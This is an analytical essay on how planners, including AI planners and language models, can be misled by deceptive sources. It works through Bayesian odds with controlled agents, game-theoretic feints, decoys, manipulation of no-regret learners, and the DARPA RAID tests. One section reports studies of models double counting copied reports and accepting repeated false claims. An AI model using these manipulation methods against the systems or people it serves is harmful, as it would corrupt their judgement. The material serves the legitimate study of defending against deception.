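In Bayes' theorem, the revised odds of one hypothesis against another, $R$, equal the prior odds, $P$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, $L$. $L$ is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a foreign army that moves troops to a border. If an analyst judges the move twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, $L$ is 2 and the odds of war double. The analyst only has to judge how well each hypothesis explains the troop movement, not whether war is coming.

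In an invented example, a military staff starts with even odds on whether a landing will be at Calais or in Normandy. Each honest agent it has in England has incomplete information and reports the true site with probability 0.75. A report of Calais therefore has probability 0.75 if the landing will be at Calais and 0.25 if it will be in Normandy, so its likelihood ratio is 3. One agent's report of Calais moves the odds to 3 to 1, a second agent's to 9 to 1, and a third's to 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96 per cent.

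The multiplication is valid only if the agents make their mistakes independently. When they do, agreement is strong evidence. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services should reason about human informants, gives the example of two people who separately guess the same seven-digit number. Neither guess is evidence on its own, but the two would match by chance only one time in ten million. Even then, the analyst first has to rule out that both people were repeating a familiar number, such as a taxi firm's phone number.

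### Three agents with one controller

Suppose the planner allows a 20 per cent chance that one enemy officer controls all three agents and would have them say Calais wherever the landing was. There are now two ways to get three reports of Calais. Either the agents are honest and happen to agree, or the controller wrote all three reports. With $c$ for the prior probability of control and $n$ for the number of agents, all of whom say Calais, the odds are:

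$$\frac{P(\text{Calais})}{P(\text{Normandy})} = \frac{(1-c)\times 0.75^{\,n} + c}{(1-c)\times 0.25^{\,n} + c}$$

For three agents and $c = 0.2$, this comes to 0.5375 divided by 0.2125, or about 2.5 to 1, so the probability of Calais is 72 per cent instead of 96. The reports also raise the planner's probability that the agents are controlled from 20 per cent to 53, because three controlled agents would never disagree and three honest ones often would.

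The estimate depends on whether the planner suspects the three agents jointly or separately. If each agent has a separate 20 per cent chance of being under enemy control, each report multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 3, so three reports still give 8 to 1, and ten give 1,024 to 1. Discounting each source individually, as careful staffs habitually do, therefore offers little protection against an enemy who has captured the whole network.

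### Why more agreement can lower confidence

The table gives the odds for Calais when every agent names it.

| Agents who agree | Planner never considers control | 1% chance of control | 20% chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 16.8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 23.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
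| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

If the planner allows a 1 per cent chance that the enemy controls the agents, its confidence in the site they name peaks when four agents agree and then falls as more do. Ten honest agents would all name the right site only about 6 per cent of the time, so agreement among all ten suggests enemy control. On the same ten reports, a planner that ignores this possibility puts the odds in favour of the site at more than 59,000 to 1.

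Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from experiments with witnesses and assumed that in 1 per cent of line-ups a flaw, such as a suspect who stands out, leads nearly every witness to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could then make guilt 95 per cent certain. They connect this with an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge found him guilty.

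Reports that disagree slightly can be more convincing than unanimous ones. If two of the three agents say Calais and one says Normandy, the planner with a 20 per cent suspicion can rule out a deceiver who makes them all say Calais. The odds are then 3 to 1 in favour of Calais, slightly better than if all three had said Calais. A deceiver who knows this will plant a dissenter, and a planner may expect him to. The example also assumes that the deceiver has the agents say Calais whatever the truth is, which works in his favour. If he would push Calais only when the landing was going somewhere else, a long enough run of agreement would point to Normandy.

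### The missing hypothesis

The same three reports give an estimate of 96 per cent if the planner's model leaves out the controller and 72 per cent if it includes the controller. Most of the error therefore comes from leaving deception out of the model or giving it too small a prior. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because updating multiplies the prior. A very small prior is almost as bad. If the prior is one in a million, ten agents who all agree still leave the odds at about 29,000 to 1 against deception.

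More computing power does not fix this. In *Military Deception*, the RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that any method of combining information is limited by the assumptions built into it, and that wrong assumptions will lead even a superintelligent machine to wrong conclusions. Collecting more reports doesn't fix it either if they come through channels the enemy controls, because they would only move the planner further down the second column of the table.

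### Where could the prior come from?

A designer still has to choose a value for $c$, and history is the obvious source. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), which applies experimental psychology to intelligence work, discusses the 68 strategic cases in Barton Whaley's collection. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited something the target already believed.

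Neither figure is the one the planner needs. The 91 per cent is the chance that a deception works once an enemy attempts it. The planner wants the chance that an enemy is attempting one, given that reports like these have come in. Whaley's cases can't supply it, because they leave out the ordinary attacks in which nobody tried a trick. Heuer thinks that people overestimate how common deception is for much the same reason. (Deceptions that left no trace would push the error the other way.)

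Whaley found ten occasions on which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand, and in five of them the plans were planted. That suggests a prior of 50 per cent that a captured plan was planted. But with only ten cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent. The sample also includes only leaks that somebody thought worth recording, which may not be typical.

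An enemy can manipulate even the record of a particular source, which looks like better evidence. NATO's grading standard rates a source by how often its past reports proved true, so *From Unreliable Sources* points out that an enemy can send a stream of accurate but trivial reports and then one large lie. (Garbo's late warning on D-Day was one such accurate report.) The standard also gives its top mark for credibility to information that another source confirms, which is sound only if the two sources are separate. The essay recommends tracing each report back through the people who passed it on. This at least addresses whether the sources are separate, since agents who share a recruiter, a paymaster or a radio operator could all have fallen into enemy hands together.

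The prior must not come from the conclusion. Zlotnick warns that an analyst who rates a source by whether he likes what it reports is in "a circular rut from which no mathematics can rescue him". His example is a Cuban refugee in 1962 who says he has seen missiles near Havana. An analyst who thinks Moscow would never send missiles will call the refugee unreliable, then cite the lack of reliable reports as evidence that there are none.

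The value of $c$ will be a judgement, and probably a poor one. With three agents, any value between 10 and 30 per cent gives odds between about 4.2 and 1.9 to 1. That range is narrow compared with its distance from 27 to 1, the odds when $c$ is zero.

### The cost of suspicion

It might seem safest, then, to set $c$ high. But a suspicious planner also throws away true warnings.

The suspicion that protected the planner from three false reports can also make it discount true ones. In this version of the example, the staff already believes in Calais, at 9 to 1, before any agent reports, but the landing will be in Normandy and three honest agents say so. A planner that trusts them divides its odds on Calais by 27 and correctly ends at 3 to 1 for Normandy. A planner that sees a 20 per cent chance that somebody is making all three say Normandy divides by only 2.5, so it still favours Calais at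 about 3.6 to 1.

In the cases Whaley studied where military plans reached the enemy, the enemy accepted all five planted sets as genuine and rejected four of the five real ones as fakes. Heuer adds that in November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem to be most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat did make the visit.

Heuer's explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. An analyst who doubts all the evidence relies more on his preconceptions, and the reports he dismisses as deceptive will almost certainly be the ones that don't fit them. A general warning to watch for deception can therefore help a deceiver who is reinforcing what the target already thinks. A suspicion of deception is also hard to disprove, since almost any fact can be explained as part of the deception.

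A planner could instead give more weight to immediate signs of an attack. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi recommended this after studying five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In all five, the victims discounted signs of the attack. Heuer thinks the advice may well be sound but objects that Ben-Zvi left out cases in which a staff was right to discount alarming signs. Reacting to every such sign means more false alarms. An enemy can also cause false alarms on purpose until the staff stops responding.

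### From the estimate to the order

An estimate affects the outcome only if it changes where troops are sent. Under the losses assumed earlier, holding the reserve at Calais is justified when the chance of a landing there is above 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3.

Both planners' estimates are far above the threshold for giving the order. One puts the probability of Calais at 96 per cent and the other at 72, and they give the same order. A planner with no agents would put it at 50 per cent and also give that order, so it is unclear what the deceiver has gained.

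The deception delays the planner's response. Once troops land in Normandy, the planner starts to receive true evidence that this is the main attack. A planner that begins at even odds on Calais needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to reach the threshold, which is one good report from a channel outside the suspect network. A suspicious planner at 2.5 to 1 needs a ratio of about 7.6, or two such reports, and a credulous planner at 27 to 1 needs 81, or four reports. If one report of that quality arrived each week, the suspicious planner would keep its reserve at Calais for two weeks and the credulous one for four.

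Other decisions have higher thresholds. Suppose that before the landing the reserve sits inland, within reach of both coasts, and that moving it to Calais is worthwhile only if the probability of a landing there is above 80 per cent. A planner at 96 per cent would move the reserve, but a planner at 72 per cent would not, so the deception hypothesis changes what the planner orders as well as its estimate. Against a planner with a 1 per cent suspicion of deception, the deceiver would do better with four agents than with twenty, because twenty would lower the estimate to 57 per cent and the reserve would stay inland.

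The deceiver only needs to keep the estimate on one side of a threshold until the operation ends. Ambiguity-increasing deception is enough when the threshold is low, but a high threshold requires misleading deception, which takes more evidence and is easier to overdo.

Zlotnick's reanalysis of the Cuban missile crisis shows how much depends on the probability at which a government decides to act. In 1967, already knowing the outcome, the CIA team worked through the evidence of 1962 item by item. They started with odds of ten to one against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The odds were three to one against by mid-September and even by the end of the first week in October. Odds of three to one against support the official estimate of that September, which judged the missiles unlikely, but they also mean a 25 per cent chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many governments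 would act on that.

### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Most human staffs don't multiply odds, and they depart from the rule in fairly regular ways. Heuer reports that people tend to either accept or reject a doubtful source, and then treat a source they accept as wholly reliable. In the example, a staff would discuss the 20 per cent chance of control, decide that the agents were probably genuine, and keep using odds of 27 to 1. People also have more confidence in a small set of reports that agree than in a larger set with some conflict, which helps a deceiver who controls a few agents. Heuer's evidence comes mostly from laboratories, and he admits that it is hard to show that one of these tendencies caused any particular historical mistake.

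Other experiments found the opposite fault, too much caution. At the University of Michigan, volunteers read invented intelligence and judged the likelihood ratio of each item. By their own figures, the odds should have reached 19 to 1 in favour of war, but when asked directly they typically said 2 to 1. When the evidence favoured peace by the same margin, they said about 6 to 1. Zlotnick took this as a reason to let a machine do the multiplying. This caution happens to help against a deceiver, because someone who says 2 to 1 when the reports imply 19 to 1 ends up close to the estimate of the planner that allowed for a controller, even without considering that there might be one. A program that multiplies the ratios correctly lacks this protection unless somebody adds the hypothesis of a controller. The same caution also makes people slow to accept a true warning.

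People also tend to keep an impression after learning that its source was false. British intelligence once tried to expose one of its own double agents, to make the others seem more credible, and the Germans went on trusting him. A program that has stored the likelihood ratio of every report can delete one agent's reports and instantly recalculate its estimate, but one that has kept only a running summary may not be able to.

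Engineers call the machine's characteristic error double counting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that streams of data may be correlated because they rely on the same map, or because one stream already includes the other. Software that treats them as independent becomes overconfident. *State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two machines pass a single measurement back and forth and count it as new information each time. Their calculated error shrinks towards zero without any new measurement. The book compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true". Something similar could happen if two headquarters each fed the other's estimate into their own.

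When engineers know how strongly the sources are correlated, they can correct for it. If $k$ sources have normally distributed errors with correlation $\rho$, together they are worth this many independent ones:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide less information than 1.6 independent sources. When the correlation is unknown, a method called covariance intersection can combine the estimates without overstating their certainty, however much the sources overlap, but it loses some precision. These methods account for accidental errors that sources share, so they keep a planner from counting one source ten times, but they don't detect whether that source is lying.

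A simpler remedy is to count each source once. Zlotnick's team did this by hand in 1967 by treating events, not reports, as its units of evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tried it on language models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each of their 2,976 puzzles had two sources with three reports each, and they told the models exactly how much the reports from one source depended on each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the calculation almost perfectly without further help. Where three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, both models gave them a weight of 1.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, running without a reasoning step, gave them a weight of 2.64. It also counted three reports that were bound to be identical as nearly three independent ones, when they were worth one. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed too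 close to its prior.

Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. The two strongest models followed the instruction exactly, so their answers got worse when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. The best current models can therefore do the arithmetic in this section when someone tells them how the sources are related, which is the information a deceiver works hardest to hide.

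Models do less well when they have to judge the relationship between reports for themselves, at least the older and smaller models that *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested on false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21 per cent of the claims after one news report and 90 per cent after three identical reports under different outlets' names. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change its acceptance rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note. But when the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim without a note and 36 per cent with one.

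Something like Magruder's principle also seems to apply to language models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible than when it is equally frequent but doesn't match. It also found that most models heavily discount exact repetition, which is hard to reconcile with phi4's behaviour. The outlets' names may explain part of the difference, since phi4 accepted only 62 per cent of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

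In the study by Metales and colleagues, filtering out copies before the models saw them reduced the number of false claims the models accepted. This filtering works only on reports that derive from one another. The researchers list as unsolved the case in which sources agree on a false claim in advance and then each write their own account of it, which is how the Twenty Committee ran its agents.

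## Can a planner that expects deception still be deceived?

A planner that suspects its sources still has to guess how likely it is that someone controls them, and a deceiver can exploit a bad guess. The planner can protect itself without relying on that guess by using game theory to choose a plan whose average result is acceptable whatever the enemy says or does.

### The Calais and Normandy game

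An attacker can land at Calais or in Normandy, and a defender can guard only one of them. Landing undefended is worth 2 to the attacker at Calais and 1 in Normandy, while landing at a defended site is worth 0. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's gain | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lands at Calais | 0 | 2 |
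| Attacker lands in Normandy | 1 | 0 |

If the defender always guarded Calais, the attacker would always land in Normandy. The defender would then do better to move there, which would leave Calais open. Neither side can safely settle on one site, so both have to choose at random. Let $d$ be the probability that the defender guards Calais. On average, a landing at Calais gains $2(1-d)$ and a landing in Normandy gains $d$. The defender wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

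$$2(1-d) = d, \qquad d = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The defender therefore guards Calais two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack worth 2/3 on average wherever it lands. By the same reasoning, the attacker goes to Calais one-third of the time. These are equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Now suppose the attacker can announce a landing site beforehand, truthfully or not, without penalty. A defender who ignores the message and guards Calais two times in three still loses 2/3 on average, so a false message doesn't help the attacker. The economist Vincent Crawford explains why this holds in general in *Deceived while Rational?* (2019). If the message contained useful information, the defender would use it to the attacker's disadvantage, so the attacker would do better to make it uninformative.

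If the defender believes the message, the attacker announces Normandy, lands at Calais and gains 2, three times the equilibrium value. The standard measure of this weakness is exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium value the best possible opponent can gain against a strategy.

| Defender's rule | Attacker's best plan | Attacker's gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Calais two times in three, ignore messages | any | 2/3 | 0 |
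| Always guard Calais | land in Normandy | 1 | 1/3 |
| Toss a fair coin | land at Calais | 1 | 1/3 |
| Believe the message | announce Normandy, land at Calais | 2 | 4/3 |
| Assume the message is a lie | announce Calais, land at Calais | 2 | 4/3 |

A defender who always assumes a lie does as badly as one who believes everything, because the attacker can beat him by telling the truth. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by a good road or a bad one. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires on the bad road and waits there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught.

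Zero exploitability does not guarantee that the defender will guard the right site. In equilibrium, the defender is at the wrong site five times in nine. The most common outcome, four times in nine, is a landing in Normandy while the defender guards Calais. An observer who saw that happen once could not tell whether the defender had been fooled or had played perfectly and been unlucky.

### Why feint at Calais?

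Crawford sees two puzzles in Fortitude. The Germans believed a signal that an enemy could easily fake, which no player in equilibrium would do. If the Allies expected the Germans to believe it, they could also have feinted at Normandy and taken Calais, the more valuable target.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) explains both by assuming that only some players reason strategically. Each side may be naive or sophisticated, and neither knows which kind it is facing. Naive Germans follow a fixed rule, either believing the message or assuming the opposite. Naive Allies choose whichever message they think will fool the Germans. Because they expect the deception to work, they all land at Calais, where success is worth more. Sophisticated players know how common each kind is and choose the best response to that mix of naive and sophisticated opponents.

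In an invented example using the payoffs above, 60 of 100 possible Allied staffs are naive and 40 are sophisticated. Half of the naive staffs announce Normandy and half announce Calais as a double bluff, but all 60 land at Calais. The 40 sophisticated staffs announce Calais and land in Normandy.

Suppose a sophisticated German hears "Calais". Of the 100 staffs, 70 would send that message and 30 of those would mean it, so the probability of a landing at Calais is 43 per cent. Leaving Calais open would do him twice as much harm as leaving Normandy open, so he should guard Calais if that probability is above one third, as it is here. If he hears "Normandy", he also guards Calais, because every staff that sends that message is lying.

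The sophisticated Allies can work all this out. Let $s$ be the share of Germans who are sophisticated, and suppose that the rest believe what they hear. Feinting at Normandy and landing at Calais succeeds only against the believers and gains $2(1-s)$ on average. Feinting at Calais and landing in Normandy succeeds against everyone and gains 1. The second plan is better whenever

$$2(1-s) < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

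So the Allies feint at Calais if they think the Germans are probably too clever to leave it open. They would attack Calais, the bigger prize, only if they thought the Germans were probably gullible.

Crawford describes the result as rational players exploiting naive ones without being fooled themselves. The sophisticated German's beliefs fit that description, since his 43 per cent is the correct probability, but he still loses to every sophisticated Allied staff he meets. An AI planner that models its enemy on how most enemies behave would be in the same position. Its estimates could be right on average, and an unusually able opponent could still beat it every time by doing what most enemies don't.

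This pattern breaks down if sophisticated Allies are very common. If there are 80 sophisticated Allies and 10 naive double-bluffers, only one "Calais" message in nine is true, so the sophisticated German defends Normandy instead. Both sides then have to randomise again. Crawford finds that in these cases the sophisticated players' strategies also protect naive players on their own side from exploitation.

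Crawford admits that the history was much more complex. His model treats Patton's phantom army as a message that took no resources to send, which is untrue. It also leaves out that the Germans already expected a landing at Calais, which by Magruder's principle would have made a feint at Normandy less convincing. That expectation is a simpler answer to his second puzzle than the one his model gives, and probably explains more of what happened.

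### Decoys and imperfect scouts

Ignoring every message is right only when the enemy can send false messages as easily as true ones. Most photographs that appear to show tanks do show real tanks, and a planner that discarded them all would lose far more than it gained. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) models this more common case, in which the evidence is useful but the enemy can tamper with it.

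Two commanders each prepare one of two plans. The first commander wins if the plans match, and the second wins if they differ. Each then receives a scouting report on the other's preparations that is right more often than not. If either dislikes his position, both start again instead of fighting.

Suppose two commanders fight only when each has good news from his own scouts. The first commander's scouts are right 75 per cent of the time and the second's 67 per cent. The first commander wins 60 per cent of the battles. A naive commander in his place would expect to win 75 per cent, because he forgets that the enemy has also had good news. An enemy's willingness to fight is therefore a reason for a planner to be less confident of winning.

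Kuhle then gives one commander the initiative, meaning that he can force a battle whenever he likes the look of it. He now wins exactly as often as his scouts are right. The other commander responds with decoys. With probability $\delta$ a decoy replaces the true picture, and it shows the wrong plan with probability $\xi$, which the deceiver chooses. If the scouts are right with probability $p$ when there is no decoy, the picture as a whole is right with probability

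$$\tilde p = (1-\delta)\,p + \delta\,(1-\xi)$$

A deceiver facing an unsuspecting opponent always shows the wrong plan. Against a wary opponent this can backfire, because if the picture were right only 40 per cent of the time, the commander would do the opposite of what it suggested and win 60 per cent of his battles. The deceiver does best by letting some decoys show the true plan, so that the picture is right only half the time and is no help to the commander. When scouts are right 80 per cent of the time ($p$ = 0.8) and decoys replace half of the pictures, one decoy in five should show the true plan. The table applies Kuhle's formula with the same value of $p$.

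| Share of pictures that decoys replace | Wary commander wins | Unsuspecting commander wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 50% | 20% |

Expecting decoys makes no difference while they are rare, because the picture is still worth following. Once decoys are common, a commander who expects them can keep his chances from falling below even. Kuhle concludes that the most vulnerable player is an unsuspecting one who uses his power to force engagements. An AI planner would be such a player if it recommended a strike whenever the picture looked favourable, without allowing for decoys. However, Kuhle assumes that the wary commander knows how often decoys get through, which a real staff would have to estimate.

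### Truth before the lie

The equilibrium defender in the Calais game ignores a source that might belong to the enemy. But he would like to use a genuine source, and the deceiver can exploit this. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how a person decides whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An informant becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive.

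In the Calais game, relying on a source costs nothing if it is genuine and 2 if it is hostile, while ignoring it costs 2/3. Relying on the source is therefore the better choice when the probability that it is genuine is above two thirds. Suppose the planner starts at one half. How quickly true reports change its mind depends on how it thinks a hostile source would behave:

- If it assumes that a hostile source would be truthful about small matters half of the time, two correct reports bring the probability to 80 per cent, and it starts to rely on the source.
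- If it assumes that a hostile source would be truthful nine times in ten, it needs seven correct reports.
- If it assumes that a hostile source would always be truthful until the decisive moment, no number of correct reports will persuade it.

The last assumption defeats the trick, but it also prevents a genuine agent from ever earning the planner's trust through accurate reports. A better defence is to give credit only for reports that harmed the enemy.

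A patient deceiver may accept that loss. In the Calais game, each honest warning lets the defender guard the right site, so the attacker loses the 2/3 he would otherwise have expected. A successful lie gains him 2 instead of 2/3. If all the battles are equally important, the lie more than makes up for one honest warning and exactly makes up for two. But if the last battle is worth ten times as much as each earlier one, the attacker can give honest warnings before as many as 19 small battles and still come out ahead. This method suits strategic deception because so much can depend on a single landing.

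A deceiver can also build false trust by not acting on what it knows. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who has secret intelligence about a target and holds back from using it in order to appear ignorant. The target then acts on its own information more openly, which gives the spy more to exploit later. The Allies had a similar problem with Ultra, because the Germans would have changed their ciphers if the Allies had acted on every German message they read. A planner that judges its communications secure because the enemy never seems to react would be vulnerable to the same deception.

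### Leading a predictable learner

A planner could track how well each action has worked against the enemy instead of reasoning about what the enemy wants. A common goal for this kind of learning is "no regret", which means that over many rounds the learner does about as well as if it had always played the best single action. Many standard methods, called mean-based, achieve this by mostly playing whichever action has the highest total score so far.

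*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows how an opponent can lead a learner of this kind. It compares the opponent's result with the Stackelberg value, the most he could get by announcing his strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best reply. In the paper's example, the opponent is the leader and chooses Top or Bottom, while the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The first number in each cell is the leader's gain and the second is the learner's.

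| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but over 100 rounds the leader can average about 1 per round. He plays Top for the first 50. Left scores slightly higher than the other options, so the learner settles on it and the leader gains nothing. Middle would have lost 1 in every round, so its score falls to −50. The leader then switches to Bottom, and Left's score soon drops below zero. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its score doesn't climb back to zero until the end. So the learner plays Right, and the leader collects 2 in nearly every remaining round.

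The learner has still met its own standard, which is that no single action would have done noticeably better over all 100 rounds. Middle doesn't, because its early losses cancel its later gains. The deceiver uses the early rounds to build a record that misleads the learner later. Ionov's advice to repeat an exercise until the enemy takes it for routine relies on the same weakness.

This result doesn't apply to the Calais and Normandy game. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can't gain more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is zero-sum or if the learner has only two actions, and both are true of that game. A learner can also protect itself in any game by checking each of its actions separately. In the example, checking the rounds in which it played Right would show that Middle would have been better in all of them. Algorithms that guarantee this protection are called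 no-swap-regret algorithms, and against them the leader gets no more than the Stackelberg value.

To lead a learner, the leader also has to know what each outcome is worth to the learner, or find out by playing. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), finding the best strategy to commit to may take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game, and in one example this growth is unavoidable against a mean-based learner. Facing several learners weakens the leader's position further. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the leader gets less than the Stackelberg value.

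The protective results are less reassuring in a real war than in the Calais game, because wars are not zero-sum (both sides can lose) and a staff usually has more than two options. The proofs also concern averages over many rounds of equal importance, so a planner that did well against nine feints meant to set it up, then lost its army in the tenth round, would still have a good average.

No public description of a fielded AI planner shows it learning from the enemy round by round in this way. If a planner did, an enemy who knew its updating rule could predict its next move from his own past moves.

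### Planning against every possible decoy

Engineers have tried to build an estimator that accounts for deception from the start. *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making* (McEneaney and Singh, 2007) tests the idea on a small simulated battle. Red has four ground units, such as tanks, which can approach a valuable Blue asset along different roads. Red can use stealth to hide units on one road and decoys to exaggerate its strength on another. Blue has two unmanned aircraft, which need at least two time steps to switch roads. Blue loses 20 points if Red takes the asset, plus 1 point for each Red unit that survives.

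The paper compares three ways for Blue to choose its moves. In the naive method, Blue finds the most likely position of Red's forces and acts as if it were certain. Red can exploit this by making a false position look the most likely.

The risk-averse method also considers how bad each position would be. For every possible position $i$ it adds the logarithm of the probability $q_i$ to the expected loss $V_i$, weighted by a caution setting $\kappa$, and prepares for the position with the highest total:

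$$\log q_i + \kappa V_i$$

Suppose Blue thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Red is on the left, with an expected loss of 2, and a 20 per cent chance that Red is on the right, with an expected loss of 5. Blue prepares for the left when $\kappa$ is zero and for the right once $\kappa$ passes about 0.46. At very high values of $\kappa$, Blue ignores its observations and always assumes the worst.

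The deception-robust method works backwards from what Red might have done. Blue goes through the sequences of moves, stealth and decoys that Red could have used, and works out what Blue would now believe in each case. This produces a set of beliefs, $q$, that Red could have planted. Each has a score $I(q)$ for the worst that Red could have achieved while planting it. For each action $u$, Blue adds the future loss it would expect if it held that belief, $L(q,u)$. It then picks the action with the smallest worst case:

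$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \max_{q}\ \big[\, I(q) + L(q,u) \,\big]$$

The deception-robust method did best in the simulation. McEneaney and Singh call the naive approach "highly suboptimal", but they show the size of the gain only in a chart. The risk-averse method came closest to the deception-robust one when $\kappa$ was between 0.5 and 0.6. When $\kappa$ was large, it made Blue so cautious that Blue did worse than with the naive method. The best setting depends on the problem, and a deceiver who knew which setting the planner used could exploit it. The more weight a planner gives to its worst case, the easier it is to tie down its forces by threatening the place it rates as the worst to lose, as happened at Calais.

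The main drawback of the deception-robust method is the amount of computation it needs. In the worst case, each extra time step multiplies the work by the number of Red's options. With four options, there are about a million combinations after ten steps and a trillion after twenty, so a computer a million times faster could plan only about ten steps further. Pruning the unimportant combinations helps, and McEneaney and Singh regard it as essential. In a later paper, *Idempotent Method for Deception Games*, McEneaney applies related mathematics to a game in which one player searches for hidden objects, and again finds what he calls a "very high curse-of-complexity". The guarantee also rests on a mathematical assumption that McEneaney and Singh admit is "difficult to verify" for any given problem.

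Their test had four tanks and two aircraft, while a general staff has to track hundreds of units for months. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried such estimation against human opponents, but only in tactical fights. A planner making a decision on the scale of Fortitude would have to leave out most of what the enemy could do.

### Outside the planner's model

An equilibrium strategy limits the planner's average losses in the game it has modelled. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu warn in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) that such models are useful only insofar as they capture real features of the conflict. Go and Stratego have complete rules but are too large to solve exactly, and a program's approximate solution can leave gaps for an opponent to find. In war, the planner's model may also have the wrong rules, possibly because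 the enemy misled the planner.

In 1944 German planners thought an invading army would soon need a major port, which made the Normandy beaches look less valuable. The Allies towed prefabricated harbours across the Channel. Suppose this raised the value of an undefended Normandy from 1 to 2, equal to that of Calais, without the defender's knowledge. The defender still guards Calais two-thirds of the time and expects to lose no more than 2/3 on average. The attacker lands in Normandy every time and gains 4/3 on average. If the defender had known the true value, he would have guarded each site half the time and lost an average of 1. The attacker gained this advantage by hiding the harbours, without having to send a false message.

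A planner does worse if it has left out a possible landing site. If the attacker can also land in Brittany, which is worth 1.5 to him undefended, he gains that amount every time because the planner never guards it. A planner that included all three sites could have limited his gain to about 0.92.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the random choice secret. If the attacker can read the defender's orders, he can see which site is guarded and land at the other. He gains 1 two times in three and 2 the rest of the time, an average of 4/3, which is double what the equilibrium strategy was meant to allow. The defender would do better to always guard Calais, which limits the loss to 1. But the defender would first have to suspect that someone was reading his orders, and in 1944 the Germans continued to trust their ciphers.

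## How have machines performed against deception in controlled tests?

Few experiments have given a machine and a human staff the same job against an enemy who was free to deceive them. The best documented come from the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme, which DARPA ran from 2004 to 2008. RAID's software estimated where a guerrilla force was in a city, what it would do next and which of its movements were tricks. It also recommended moves to the friendly commander, so it was a full AI planner, though for an infantry company rather than an army.

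The software's Deception Reasoning Module looked for enemy deception. It combined several methods, including the deception-robust estimation that McEneaney and Singh developed. According to Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, the designers wanted it to consider what the enemy knew about the friendly force and believed about its sensors, and how much effort a ruse would require. Where more than one explanation was likely, it would offer several, each with a probability and links to the evidence.

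### Nine feints in plain view

DARPA held the first two experiments in 2005, using an Army combat simulator. The friendly side, Blue, had 18 four-man teams and five Stryker armoured vehicles. The enemy, Red, had 20 three-man teams with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics they liked. The same Blue commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts, two for operations and two for intelligence. Nobody told the Red players whether Blue was using RAID or the human staff, and in interviews afterwards they couldn't tell.

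Ownby and Kott (2006) report in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* that Red attempted nine feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff identified three. They state that this difference is not statistically significant. With only nine feints, RAID's result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 14 and 79 per cent, and the range for the staff is nearly the same. Interpreting the result also requires a count of false alarms, because a detector that labelled every move a feint would have identified all nine. Their account of the feints doesn't give that count.

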